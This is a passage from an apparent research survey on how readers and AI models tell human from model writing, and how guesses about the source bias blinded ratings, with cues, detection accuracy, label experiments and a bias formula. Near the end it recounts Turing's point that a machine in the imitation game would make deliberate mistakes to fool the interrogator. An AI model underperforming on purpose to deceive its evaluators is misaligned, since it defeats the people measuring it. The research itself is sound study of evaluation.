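Human text probably contains more typos than model text, and a spelling checker can count them. Neither Biber's features nor Jiang and Hyland's markers of stance include spelling, so their comparisons don't show how large the difference is. It must depend heavily on editing, since a quick chat message will contain more typos than a professionally checked report. Typos are a mixed cue because some are harmless, such as a misspelt "receive" in an email, while others might do harm, such as a misplaced decimal point in a prescription.

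Researchers measure completeness by listing the points a good answer needs and counting how many appear. Completeness is a quality cue, and whether it favours the human or the model depends on the task. A model's long review has room for more points than a short human one, but it may still omit important ones. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more dates in human-written scientific text, because models are less likely to produce references and often remove them when asked to improve a draft. A missing reference can both reveal that a model wrote the paper and make the paper worse.

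Ideas are harder to count, though researchers can score how similar they are across texts. Kosch and colleagues review an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a model's ideas made individual stories better but also more alike. Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence in another experiment, where people used a model to generate ideas. Both experiments studied people with AI help, so they only suggest what models would do alone. Similar ideas are a mixed cue, and they threaten blinding mainly when one rater reads many texts, because an idea may seem original until the rater has seen it several times.

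### Where the differences come from

A base model is trained to continue text, and instruction tuning then trains it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Reinhart and colleagues compared the two stages for Llama 3. The base versions used most grammatical features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions differed much more. A simple classifier was about 75% accurate at separating base-model text from human text, and considerably more accurate with the tuned models. Larger models did not write more like people than smaller ones, so the distinctive style does not seem to come from a lack of ability.

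In part of this later training, people often compare answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If those people like orderly, tactful and thorough answers, the model will produce more of them. Cheng and colleagues found that the preference datasets they examined, which are used for training, rewarded sycophancy, meaning excessive care for the user's self-image. Reinhart and colleagues could not trace a particular habit to a particular training step because companies do not publish the details of their tuning.

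Training on preferences also helps explain why so many cues are tied to both quality and source. A habit that raters rewarded because it seemed to improve answers can reveal the source once the model uses it everywhere.

Freeburg proposes a more specific explanation for em dashes, which is that models learn from markdown files to mark boundaries with dashes and keep doing so in ordinary prose. The direct evidence is slim. The base version of a small Llama model wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, well below the human average, and the tuned version wrote none. Freeburg's comparison of developers is more persuasive, since their models used dashes at very different rates.

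Prompting removes some of these cues more easily than others. When Freeburg asked for flowing prose without markdown, headings and lists disappeared from the essays of eleven of the twelve models. Claude Opus 4.6 also almost stopped using em dashes, but GPT-4.1 still wrote 9.1 per 1,000 words, and 3.9 in a separate run that explicitly banned them. Grammatical differences can be even harder to remove. Reinhart and colleagues gave each model 500 words of the style to imitate, and large differences remained. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) also found that prompting reduced some differences only marginally.

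AI models also differ from one another in style. GPT-4o used more softening words such as "barely" and "nearly" than people did, while every version of Llama 3 used fewer. Scientific American compares such habits to an idiolect, one person's particular way of using language.

How well a cue separates human from model text depends on genre, and one measured in blog posts may be useless for comparing research summaries. Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers were much less accurate on scientific abstracts, and those trained on base-model text did no better than chance. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, a statistical model given one human text and one AI text would have correctly told which was which only about 65% of the time.

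### How quickly a cue dates

The word "delve" was once a well-known sign of ChatGPT. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked it in the abstracts of more than 200,000 articles a year from the journal publisher MDPI. Almost no abstracts contained it in 2021 or 2022. The share rose to 0.2% in 2023 and 0.3% in 2024, then fell to 0.1% in 2025. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found the same peak and sharp decline, and suggested that model updates and public awareness may both be responsible.

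Published papers are not enough to separate these explanations, because an author can delete "delve" from a draft before anyone else sees it. Geng and Trotta, cited by Kosch and colleagues, found that the use of several telltale words dropped sharply after people learned to associate them with AI in early 2024, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept rising. In the MDPI abstracts, "delve" also faded, while "enhance" rose from 8.9% of abstracts in 2024 to 11.6% in 2025.

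Freeburg's essays came straight from the models, in response to the same prompts, so human editing did not affect them. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the later GPT-5.4 used 1.4, less than half the human average. A rater who still treated the dash as a sign of AI would tend to mistake the person for the model when comparing a human essay with one by GPT-5.4.

New cues replace old ones, so any list of cues needs regular checking. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) identified the six common words that best separated 2024 abstracts from 2022 abstracts, and the five that did so for 2025. Only "enhance" and "address" were on both lists. The timing also varies by language. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), the Korean abstracts began to change in the second half of 2024, a year after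 the English abstracts of the same articles.

Morteza Dehghani, a professor at the University of Southern California, told Axios for *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) that even people who do not use AI models are starting to write more like them. Bakhshi used only human essays from before November 2022, to make sure that no AI had helped with them. Today's writers may be harder to tell from a model than the people who wrote those essays.

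### The cues by kind

The table groups the cues by how they usually affect quality, but a cue's group can change with the task. For example, spelling is part of quality in a proofreading test, and so is length in a summary with a word limit.

| Kind | Cue | Difference between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Em dashes | Many in some models, none in others |
| Style | Favourite words | Far more frequent in models, but the words change |
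| Style | Contractions and first person | Fewer in model essays; little evidence on contractions |
| Style | Triplets and rhetorical questions | More triplets and fewer questions in model essays |
| Style | Even sentence length | No clear difference |
| Mixed | Length | Models write more unless given a limit |
| Mixed | Headings and lists | Common in some models, and easy to remove by prompting |
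| Mixed | Nominalizations | About twice as frequent in GPT-4o |
| Mixed | Hedging | Less in model arguments, more in model advice |
| Mixed | Typos | Probably more in unedited human text |
| Mixed | Choice of ideas | Probably more alike across model texts |
| Quality | Completeness | Depends on the task |
| Quality | Correctness | Depends on the task |

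## How often people and models guess the source correctly

A program that counts features can usually separate human text from model text, but raters don't count features when they read. Researchers test how well readers can tell the difference by showing them texts and asking who or what wrote each one. Published accuracy ranges from 28% to 100%.

### Most readers do little better than chance

For *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. In 17 of them, the researchers were not confident that people did better than chance. The review gives 24 accuracy estimates for text, and only two are clearly above 50%. These are some of the text studies:

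| Texts | Readers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| English-to-Arabic translations | 20 language instructors | 28% |
| School essays | 60 trainee teachers | 50% |
| Full-length surgical manuscripts | 20 surgeons | 54% |
| Personal statements for medical school | 17 admissions readers | 56% |
| Hungarian stories | 576 adults | 66% |
| Personal statements for physical therapy courses | 2 admissions raters | 97% and 99% |
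| Poetry | 2 expert poets | 100% |

The extreme results are weaker evidence than they seem. The 28% is the share of machine translations that the instructors recognised. Whether they did worse than chance depends on how many human translations they also mistook for machine work. If the two poets each had to choose between two poems, they would both be right one time in four by guessing.

The count of "only two" is also partly due to small panels. Ramos based each margin of error on the number of raters, not the number of judgments. For two raters with 98% accuracy, that margin extends down to about 33%, so the physical therapy study does not count as clearly above chance. This method is fair for estimating how well raters in general would do, but those two raters identified the source of nearly every statement. The review also covers only one database, and Ramos screened the first 1,200 of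 22,541 search results.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found a similar result for news. On JudgeGPT, a website built for the study, 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news items, using a slider from 0 (certainly machine) to 100 (certainly human). The average scores for human and machine items differed by a reported 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. None of the six models, which ranged from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, was easier to recognise than the others.

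However, machines had written about 98% of the items. If the judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 were of human writing. With so few, the study would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time, and a difference of that size would let readers guess correctly about 56% of the time. The study is therefore evidence against high accuracy, but it can't show whether readers do slightly better than chance.

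Earlier experiments found similar rates. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-presentations and were right 50–52% of the time. It also cites a poetry study in which readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Readers would produce this pattern if they assumed that the better poems were written by humans.

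### Readers who write with models

Some readers do far better. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these, a model wrote another with the same title, subtitle and target length. The freelancers saw the articles one at a time in random order, without knowing that they came in pairs. They labelled each one human or AI, rated their confidence and explained their decision, without feedback on whether they were right.

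The first batch contained 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four readers who rarely or never used models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones. A fifth reader, who edited model text every day, was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience. These five experts recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled 3.3% of the human ones as AI, so they were right about 95% of the time. The other four readers were right about 52% of the time, but rated their confidence nearly as high, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with the experts' 4.4.

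The factor 2*p* − 1 in the earlier formula is about 0.05 for the inexperienced readers and 0.89 for the experts. If both groups guessed equally often and gave their guesses equal weight, the experts' ratings would be about 18 times as biased.

The experts then judged four more batches, which contained articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased articles by GPT-4o, and two sets of articles by OpenAI's o1-pro. For the last set, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the habits the experts had said they looked for. The experts' majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

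Raters in a blinded comparison usually work alone, so the individual scores are more relevant than the vote. Over all five batches, individual experts were right between 79% and 96% of the time, averaging 91%. The lowest-scoring expert treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This expert recognised 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles as AI-written, but only 17% of the first o1-pro set and none of the second, because o1-pro often wrote informally.

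Five people are too few to show how common such readers are, but a panel of professionals who draft with a chatbot every day may well include some.

### Why the results differ

Experience of model writing helps readers guess the source, but knowledge of the subject seems to help little. The surgeons in Ramos's review scored only 54% on papers in their own field. In the study by Russell and colleagues, inexperienced readers mistook any fancy word or neutral tone for a sign of AI, and wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models. The experts knew which words models overused, such as "testament". One had also noticed that models used certain names often. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles.

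A short lesson does not replace this experience. Clark and colleagues trained readers to recognize text from GPT-3, an older model, using guidelines, annotated examples, or human and AI texts to compare. Accuracy rose only to about 55%, according to *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025).

Feedback may be a better way to teach people to recognize AI-generated text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), one group found out after each text whether they had guessed correctly, while another group found out only at the end. The researchers conclude that people can learn the skill, or at least learn to recognize when they lack it. Most rating studies give no such feedback, but Arena's regular voters see the models' names after each vote, so they have many chances to learn each model's style.

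Longer texts contain more evidence of their source, but it helps only readers who know what to look for. The surgeons' manuscripts were about 2,500 words long, while the articles on which the experts scored 95% had fewer than 1,000.

The effect of genre is hard to isolate because the readers and models usually change with it. Even among personal statements for health-care courses, accuracy was 56% in one study and at least 97% in another. The choice of model can matter within a single genre. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), computer science students recognised 76% of the coursework feedback from a small model as AI, but only 51% of the feedback from a large one. They still did better than chance with the large model, because they labelled only 19% of the human feedback as AI. With equal numbers of human and large-model texts, they would have been right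 about 66% of the time. In a separate writing course, all seven students who responded identified the feedback from both models and from their instructor.

The source should also be easier to guess from a pair than from a single text, as in the earlier calculation for readers who judge by quality. Judging more texts in a session may improve accuracy at first and reduce it later. On JudgeGPT, accuracy rose over the first 15–20 items and fell after about 30, when people increasingly called everything fake. This finding is shaky because Loth and colleagues report that everyone judged at least five items, but their totals average only 2.2 per person.

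People guess the source more accurately when they know that AI may be involved. In an experiment by Kober and colleagues, also in Ramos's review, women chatted with either a person or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. Only 21 women took part, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

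These rates may not apply to blinded comparisons, because readers in a detection study know to look for AI and must guess every time. Such studies estimate how often guesses are right, but not how many raters would guess without being asked. Some readers do guess unprompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines Amazon reviews in which customers accused books of being AI-written, but does not establish how many of the accusations were correct.

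### Models as detectors

Models can now guess the source of a text better than most people. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model received one text at a time, with no web access and no writing samples for comparison. It had to judge separately whether a person or a model wrote the prose and whether a person or a model supplied the ideas (the claims, events and organisation), which gives four possible combinations.

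The texts came from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. All 72 models judged a sample of 860 texts. The table gives averages over the four combinations, with the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) for comparison.

| Model | Year | Prose correct | Ideas correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 75% | 80% | 59% |
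| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 2026 | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 94% | 97% | 91% |

Ten models also judged the full set of 36,427 texts. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon correctly identified the source of the prose 94–95% of the time and the source of the ideas 89–90% of the time. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini 4 Carbon labelled the prose of one as AI, a false positive rate of 0.01%. The rate for the other two was 0.10%.

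False positives were more common on recent news. The leading models' rates ranged from 0.5% to 5% on 812 articles published after the models' release. The true rates may be lower, because Desai and colleagues could not confirm who wrote these articles and relied on labels from Pangram, a commercial AI detector.

The models' accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower on 200 stories from after their training than on the older fiction, so they did not succeed simply by remembering public datasets. They did not depend on dates either. When the researchers changed every year in 190 texts to 2026, each of the three leading models changed at most four verdicts on prose and four on ideas, about as many as when it judged the same texts twice.

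Gemini 4 Carbon correctly identified the source of the prose in 99.7% of fully human texts and 97.3% of fully AI texts, an average of 98.5%. No guesser's average accuracy can exceed 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two collections, so TV must be about 0.97 or more, close to its maximum of 1. Some of that distance may come from how the collections were assembled, since a few datasets contain only human or only AI texts. Even so, a reader's failure to tell texts apart is poor evidence that they are alike. Loth and colleagues showed only that their participants did not distinguish machine text from human text, which is not enough to support their conclusion that machine text is "indistinguishable from human writing".

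When judging whether an idea came from a human or an AI, the models took generic recommendations as a sign of AI, and precise facts or remedies tailored to the problem as signs of a human. These cues matter especially for blinding because they largely reflect quality, since replacing a vague recommendation with a specific one makes the advice better.

AI ideas in human prose were the hardest combination to identify. The test used 50 stories in which people had retold a model's story in their own words. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 62–72% of the stories, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 98%.

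### Naming the lab behind a text

Many preference evaluations compare one model with another, so a judge might also recognise which company's model wrote an answer. To test this, Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. They asked five models to name the writer of each text, without giving them a list of candidates.

Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for almost all of them. For texts from the other eight labs, the rates were 20% and 35%, respectively. Both models usually failed to name the exact version. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

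The 98% is the share of these three labs' texts that Claude Opus 5.5 recognised, not the share of its answers naming those labs that were right. Even Claude Fable 5.2's "Anthropic" answers were correct only 51% of the time, because it also gave that answer for many texts from other labs. Desai and colleagues suggest that some of those labs trained their models on Claude's output, which would pass on its style. A judge comparing only Claude, Gemini and GPT would have fewer chances to make this mistake.

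The best detectors were also no better at recognising texts from their own model family than those from other families. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, identified the right lab for 95.7% of Claude texts, 97.7% of OpenAI texts and 99.7% of Google texts.

### What survives an AI rewrite

In 8,539 of the texts, a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written, rewritten or polished the prose. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon recognised the prose as AI in 81–83% of these, compared with 97–99% of fully AI texts. Part of the difference comes from very light editing. One dataset counts a text as AI prose when a model has changed about 2% of its words.

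The same three models still attributed the ideas to a person 97–98% of the time. A model could also score highly on these texts by attributing most ideas to people. Nemotron 3.5, a weaker model, scored 95% on them but recognised AI ideas in only 25% of fully AI texts. The three leading models recognised AI ideas in 92–95% of the fully AI texts, so they could tell human ideas from AI ideas even when a model had written all the prose.

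A rewrite can also leave clues to the individual author. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the style of human texts while keeping their meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 could name the writer of 41% of a set of private peer reviews before the rewrite and 16% after it. For research papers, where naming any co-author counted as correct, the rate fell only from 35% to 31%. The models mostly identified people whose writing was already familiar to them, so the risk to a human baseline is greatest when well-known experts write the answers.

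### Recognition by a model judge

Researchers often use a model as the judge instead of human raters. Removing the names does not reliably blind a model judge, because a strong model can often identify the source from one unlabelled text.

Desai and colleagues asked their models to identify the source but not to rate quality, so they didn't test whether a model guesses the source while grading. In terms of the earlier formula, they measured *p*, how often guesses are correct, but not *g*, how often a judge forms a guess, or *b*, how much the guess changes the score.

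Even *p* depended on how the request was worded. In a separate test on about 5,500 texts, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly identified who had the ideas 85% of the time when the researchers simply asked, and 97% of the time when they prompted it to set out and weigh the evidence. Its accuracy on prose rose only from 88% to 90%. A grading prompt includes no question about the source, but it may lead the judge to the same evidence, such as how specific a recommendation is.

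## How a guess about the source changes the rating

A rater's guess about the source biases a comparison only if it changes the score. Researchers can't measure this change by comparing the scores of texts that raters think AI wrote with the scores of texts they think humans wrote, because the two groups contain different texts. The first group may get lower scores just because its texts are worse.

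Label experiments avoid this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to read the same text labelled as human work, labelled as AI work or with no label. Since the text is the same, any difference in scores beyond chance must come from the labels.

### One story in thirty styles

For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) chose 30 passages from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 ways. The passages included a sonnet and a version in Cockney dialect. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite the plain story in the same styles. Then 556 people compared five pairs each and picked the passage that better matched the named style. One group saw no authors' names, a second saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels, so GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name.

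Without labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. The share fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% with swapped ones. Haverals and Martin call this 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels a pro-human bias, and it measures the effect of reversing both labels at once. The 7.5-point drop from no labels to correct labels, which turned a small lead for GPT-4 into a rough tie, is more useful for a blinded comparison because it shows what could happen if every rater worked out the source.

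Some of the 13.7 points may reflect respect for a famous author, since the human label named Queneau. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they used only AI judges in that version.

Those judges were 13 AI models, which had also compared the original pairs. They chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. Their bias was therefore 34.3 points, two and a half times that of people. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages by all 14, and the bias was 25.8 points. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn this bias from human writing that criticises AI work and from training that rewards deferring to people. The judges included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4, so the size of the bias may differ in current models.

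### How a label reverses a judgement

In the Cockney exercise, the human version conveys the accent through spelling, while GPT-4's relies on slang such as "geezer". When the labels were correct, the AI judge Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its choice by praising the human version's "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent". When the labels were swapped, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible". The AI judges chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 90% of the time when it was labeled as human.

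Haverals and Martin measured how common such reversals were by comparing 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two passages, first with correct labels and then with swapped ones. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When both explanations mentioned whether the passages followed the rules of the style, that argument switched from supporting one passage to supporting the other 30% of the time. Arguments about vocabulary and genre switched about as often, but those about novelty switched only 13% of the time and those about clarity 9%. For every type of argument, at least 85% of the switches favoured whichever passage was labelled as human.

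The AI judges gave these explanations after choosing, so they may have been justifying a preference they already had. The explanations are also not evidence about the human judges, who gave no reasons. Still, they suggest that asking AI judges for separate scores on several criteria may not limit bias, because the label can change how a judge applies each criterion.

Labels may sway human raters less when the writing must follow a rule that anyone can check. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. AI judges chose that attempt 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written, while the share of people choosing it fell from 39% to 18%. Only about 30 people judged the exercise in each condition, so the fall may be chance, but there is no sign that the human label made them overlook the broken rule.

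### How large the effect is in other studies

An earlier experiment found a much stronger effect in people. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) paid online workers to compare human texts with texts by GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model. The workers judged rephrased Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. The table shows how often raters in both experiments chose the AI text.

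| Raters and task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin: people, literary styles | 55% | 48% | 62% |
| Haverals and Martin: AI judges, literary styles | 49% | 30% | 64% |
| Zhu and colleagues: people, rephrasing | 51% | 35% | 68% |
| Zhu and colleagues: people, summaries | 55% | 39% | 77% |
| Zhu and colleagues: people, persuasion | 51% | 36% | 68% |

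Reversing the labels moved the workers' choices by 32 to 37 points, about as much as it moved the AI judges' choices in the other experiment. It isn't clear why these workers relied on the labels so heavily, but they may have wanted to save time on paid tasks. People in the literary experiment also seem to have used labels as a shortcut, since they took about 90 seconds to decide with labels and 116 seconds without.

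At the other extreme, *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (Parshakov et al., 2025) found only a slight effect. The researchers gave 846 people popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, each with one human answer and one AI answer, and told a random half which was which. Knowing the source raised the odds of choosing the human answer by about 12%, a change of less than three percentage points in how often people chose it. People still preferred the AI answers. Even this small shift may be due to chance. The researchers calculated their margin of error by grouping participants by gender, which gives too few groups for the method to be reliable. A simpler estimate from the 3,206 choices gives a margin of error larger than the effect.

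Studies that use rating scales also disagree. The largest, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026), reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 people. People gave lower ratings when they believed that an AI model had written the text or helped with it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business.

How noticeable the label is may explain some of the disagreement. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate relationship advice by humans and GPT-4 on a five-point scale. In their first experiment, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.1 to 0.2 points, which was not significant under the study's strict test. But 31% of participants could not correctly recall the label. In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label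 on every page and added an icon of a person or a robot. Advice labelled as human then averaged 3.91, and advice labelled as AI averaged 3.60. The true source had a larger effect than the label, as GPT-4's advice scored 0.59 points higher than the human advice.

An average can also hide different reactions among readers. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read a very short story by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.72 when credited to a human, 4.52 when credited to Claude and 4.37 with no author named, and these differences could easily be due to chance. But people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it was credited to Claude, while people with a high opinion of AI showed no such difference.

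The label also changed how much work readers thought had gone into the story. Their typical estimate was 148 minutes under the human name and 6 minutes under Claude's. Readers who imagined more work also enjoyed the story more, but the researchers did not vary imagined effort separately, so this doesn't prove that imagining more work increased their enjoyment. Without a label, the typical estimate was 75 minutes, about half the estimate for a human author but about 12 times the one for Claude. Readers with no reason to suspect AI may assume that a person wrote the text.

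*Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes earlier research on a "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe they are seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written content. Blinded comparisons often create this belief by telling raters that they will read both human and model work, without saying which is which.

### When raters supply their own labels

A source label appears before the text and sounds certain, while a rater who sees no label guesses the source from the text itself and may never be sure. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied such guesses in *A moral Turing test*.

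The researchers first collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two old GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Some scenarios were everyday choices, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five. The hardest were personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Each answer contained a yes-or-no judgement and a short justification.

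Another 153 people then each read roughly 45 unlabelled answers. For every answer, they guessed whether a person or an AI had written it and said whether they agreed with the judgement and with the justification. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess. They were right 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older model, davinci-002, and 71% of the time when they came from davinci-003.

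Participants agreed less with answers they believed were AI-made, whatever the true source, in all three kinds of scenario. When the researchers sorted the answers by true source, they found that participants agreed more with human answers about everyday choices but more with AI answers about personal dilemmas. On those dilemmas, participants also tended to attribute the answers they liked to people.

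On the personal dilemmas, the clear preference for AI answers appeared only with davinci-003, and the lower agreement with answers thought to come from an AI appeared only with davinci-002. Garcia and colleagues expect the effect of beliefs about the source to carry over to newer models better than their other findings, because they attribute it to people favouring their own group. There is reason to doubt this prediction, because the effect was absent for davinci-003 on the hardest dilemmas.

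The researchers also disguised davinci-002's answers by shortening them and adding typos. Another 77 people guessed the source of these answers less accurately, though still better than chance. They too agreed less with the answers they took for AI, and the disguise did not clearly weaken this effect.

### Whether disagreement causes the guess

Garcia and colleagues describe their result as an anti-AI bias, but it has at least two other explanations. A rater may dislike an answer first and then decide that no human would think that way. Or one feature of the text may cause both the dislike and the guess that an AI wrote it. Because the raters guessed the source themselves, the study can't separate these explanations the way a label experiment can. The bonus encouraged honest guesses, but a rater could honestly treat disagreement with an answer as a clue to its source.

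People do seem to use disagreement in this way on social media. In *Disagree?* (2021), 151 people looked at 24 Twitter accounts and decided whether each belonged to a person or a bot. A subgroup of them were more likely to suspect accounts whose politics they opposed. Vierjahn (2021) adds in *Don't Agree?*, her report on this and related surveys, that participants mostly used bot-detecting software to confirm an opinion they had already formed. *Not our kind of crowd!*, a later study of American voters, also found that party loyalty distorts people's ability to identify bots. In these studies the disagreement came before the guess, since the accounts' politics were there before anyone guessed who ran them.

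Garcia and colleagues also found that participants disagreed more often with answers that used words about costs and benefits, such as "save" and "lives", and treated this kind of language as a sign of AI. But the models were no more inclined than people to sacrifice one person for many, and davinci-003 was less inclined to do so in personal dilemmas. A reader who objects to weighing lives, and also expects machines to do it, could reject an answer and attribute it to AI without either reaction causing the other.

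Style cues allow a rough test of whether believing that AI wrote an answer lowers agreement with it. If it does, cues that make people suspect AI should lower agreement too, even though they have nothing to do with the moral argument. Length, typos and the use of "I" influenced participants' guesses about the original answers, but none had a detectable effect on agreement. This counts against a large effect of belief, but it doesn't rule out a small one, because a cue changes only some people's guesses. For example, if long answers raised the share of AI guesses by 20 points, and an AI guess lowered agreement by 10 points, long answers would lower agreement by only 2 points.

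In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the workers who saw no labels guessed which text was human before choosing the one they preferred. They guessed correctly 50% of the time for rephrasing and persuasion and 57% for summaries. Their guesses were only weakly linked to their preferences, with a correlation of about 0.07 if the test covered all 5,400 unlabelled judgements. The correlation between labels and preferences in the other two conditions was about 0.34. The workers had read both texts before guessing, so they may already have formed a preference that influenced the guess. But even if the whole link came from guesses changing preferences, these hesitant guesses would have had much less influence than a label.

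Both causes can operate together. A rater who dislikes an answer may decide that AI wrote it and then mark it down further. So researchers can't treat the score difference between answers attributed to AI and answers attributed to humans as the effect of the guess. If a rater ignores the source when scoring but attributes every answer below five out of ten to AI, the answers attributed to AI will score lower even though the guesses didn't affect any of the scores.

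### Calculating the bias

The earlier bias formula assumed that raters recognise human and model texts equally well. The more general version allows for different rates. Let *m* be the share of model texts that raters believe are AI, and *h* the share of human texts that they believe are AI. As before, *b* is the number of points that a text loses by seeming to be AI. Then

bias against the model = *b* × (*m* − *h*)

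Suppose raters believe that 72% of model texts and 22% of human texts are AI-written, the actual rates from a human baseline described later, and that this belief lowers a text's rating by 0.4 points, a figure chosen for illustration. The average model text then loses 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.288 points and the average human text loses 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.088, which biases the comparison by 0.2 points against the model. If the model texts were truly better by 0.1 points, the human texts would be rated 0.1 points higher.

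A penalty of 0.4 is somewhat larger than the 0.31 points, on a five-point scale, that Festor and colleagues found with prominent labels. At the same guess rates, their figure would produce a bias of about 0.16 points. That would hide roughly a quarter of GPT-4's 0.59-point advantage, but GPT-4 would still be well ahead. A bias of this size matters most when the human and model scores are close.

The bias depends only on the difference between the two rates. A panel that judges 95% of model texts and 45% of human texts to be AI-written produces the same bias as the panel in the example, and a panel that judges 60% of each to be AI-written produces none.

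The same reasoning works for choices between two texts. In the literary experiment, people chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped ones. If raters without labels guessed the source at random and treated their guesses as labels, they should choose GPT-4's passage 54.7% of the time, halfway between these figures. They actually chose it 55.3% of the time. If 80% of their guesses were right, the expected figure would be 50.5%, and most of GPT-4's lead would disappear. That drop is probably close to the largest that guesses this accurate could cause, since few raters will trust a guess as much as a label.

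The bias favours the model when *b* and *m* − *h* have opposite signs. This happens when raters usually guess correctly and rate work more generously when they believe it is AI, or when they penalise AI but mistake human texts for AI more often than they recognise the model's. Raters who assume the better answer is human will make this mistake whenever the model writes better. If they take 30% of model texts and 60% of human texts for AI, the same 0.4-point penalty gives the model an unearned 0.12 points.

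Multiplying a panel's average penalty by its average difference in guess rates can also give the wrong answer, because the raters who guess best may have different attitudes from the rest. Suppose half the panel uses AI daily, has a difference in guess rates of 0.8, and gives supposed AI texts an extra 0.3 points. The other half guesses at chance and takes 0.3 points off supposed AI texts. The average penalty is zero, so the multiplication gives zero. But only the first half's guesses follow the true source, and they move the result by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12 points in the model's favour. Russell and colleagues found that regular users of AI guess far better than other people, and Todasco and Cesare found that people who like AI are more willing to recommend work credited to it. If these are often the same people, a panel's correct guesses may come mainly from raters who favour the model.

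## Turing-style tests, where a better answer can count as a failure

In a Turing-style test, where the judge's guess is itself the result, a model can lose by answering better than a person would.

### Turing's arithmetic problem

In his 1950 paper, Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could give the human and the machine some sums and identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes of a kind likely to confuse the interrogator.

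A sample exchange earlier in the paper contains a mistake of this kind. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits about 30 seconds and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't point out the error, but many people would give a slow and slightly wrong answer.

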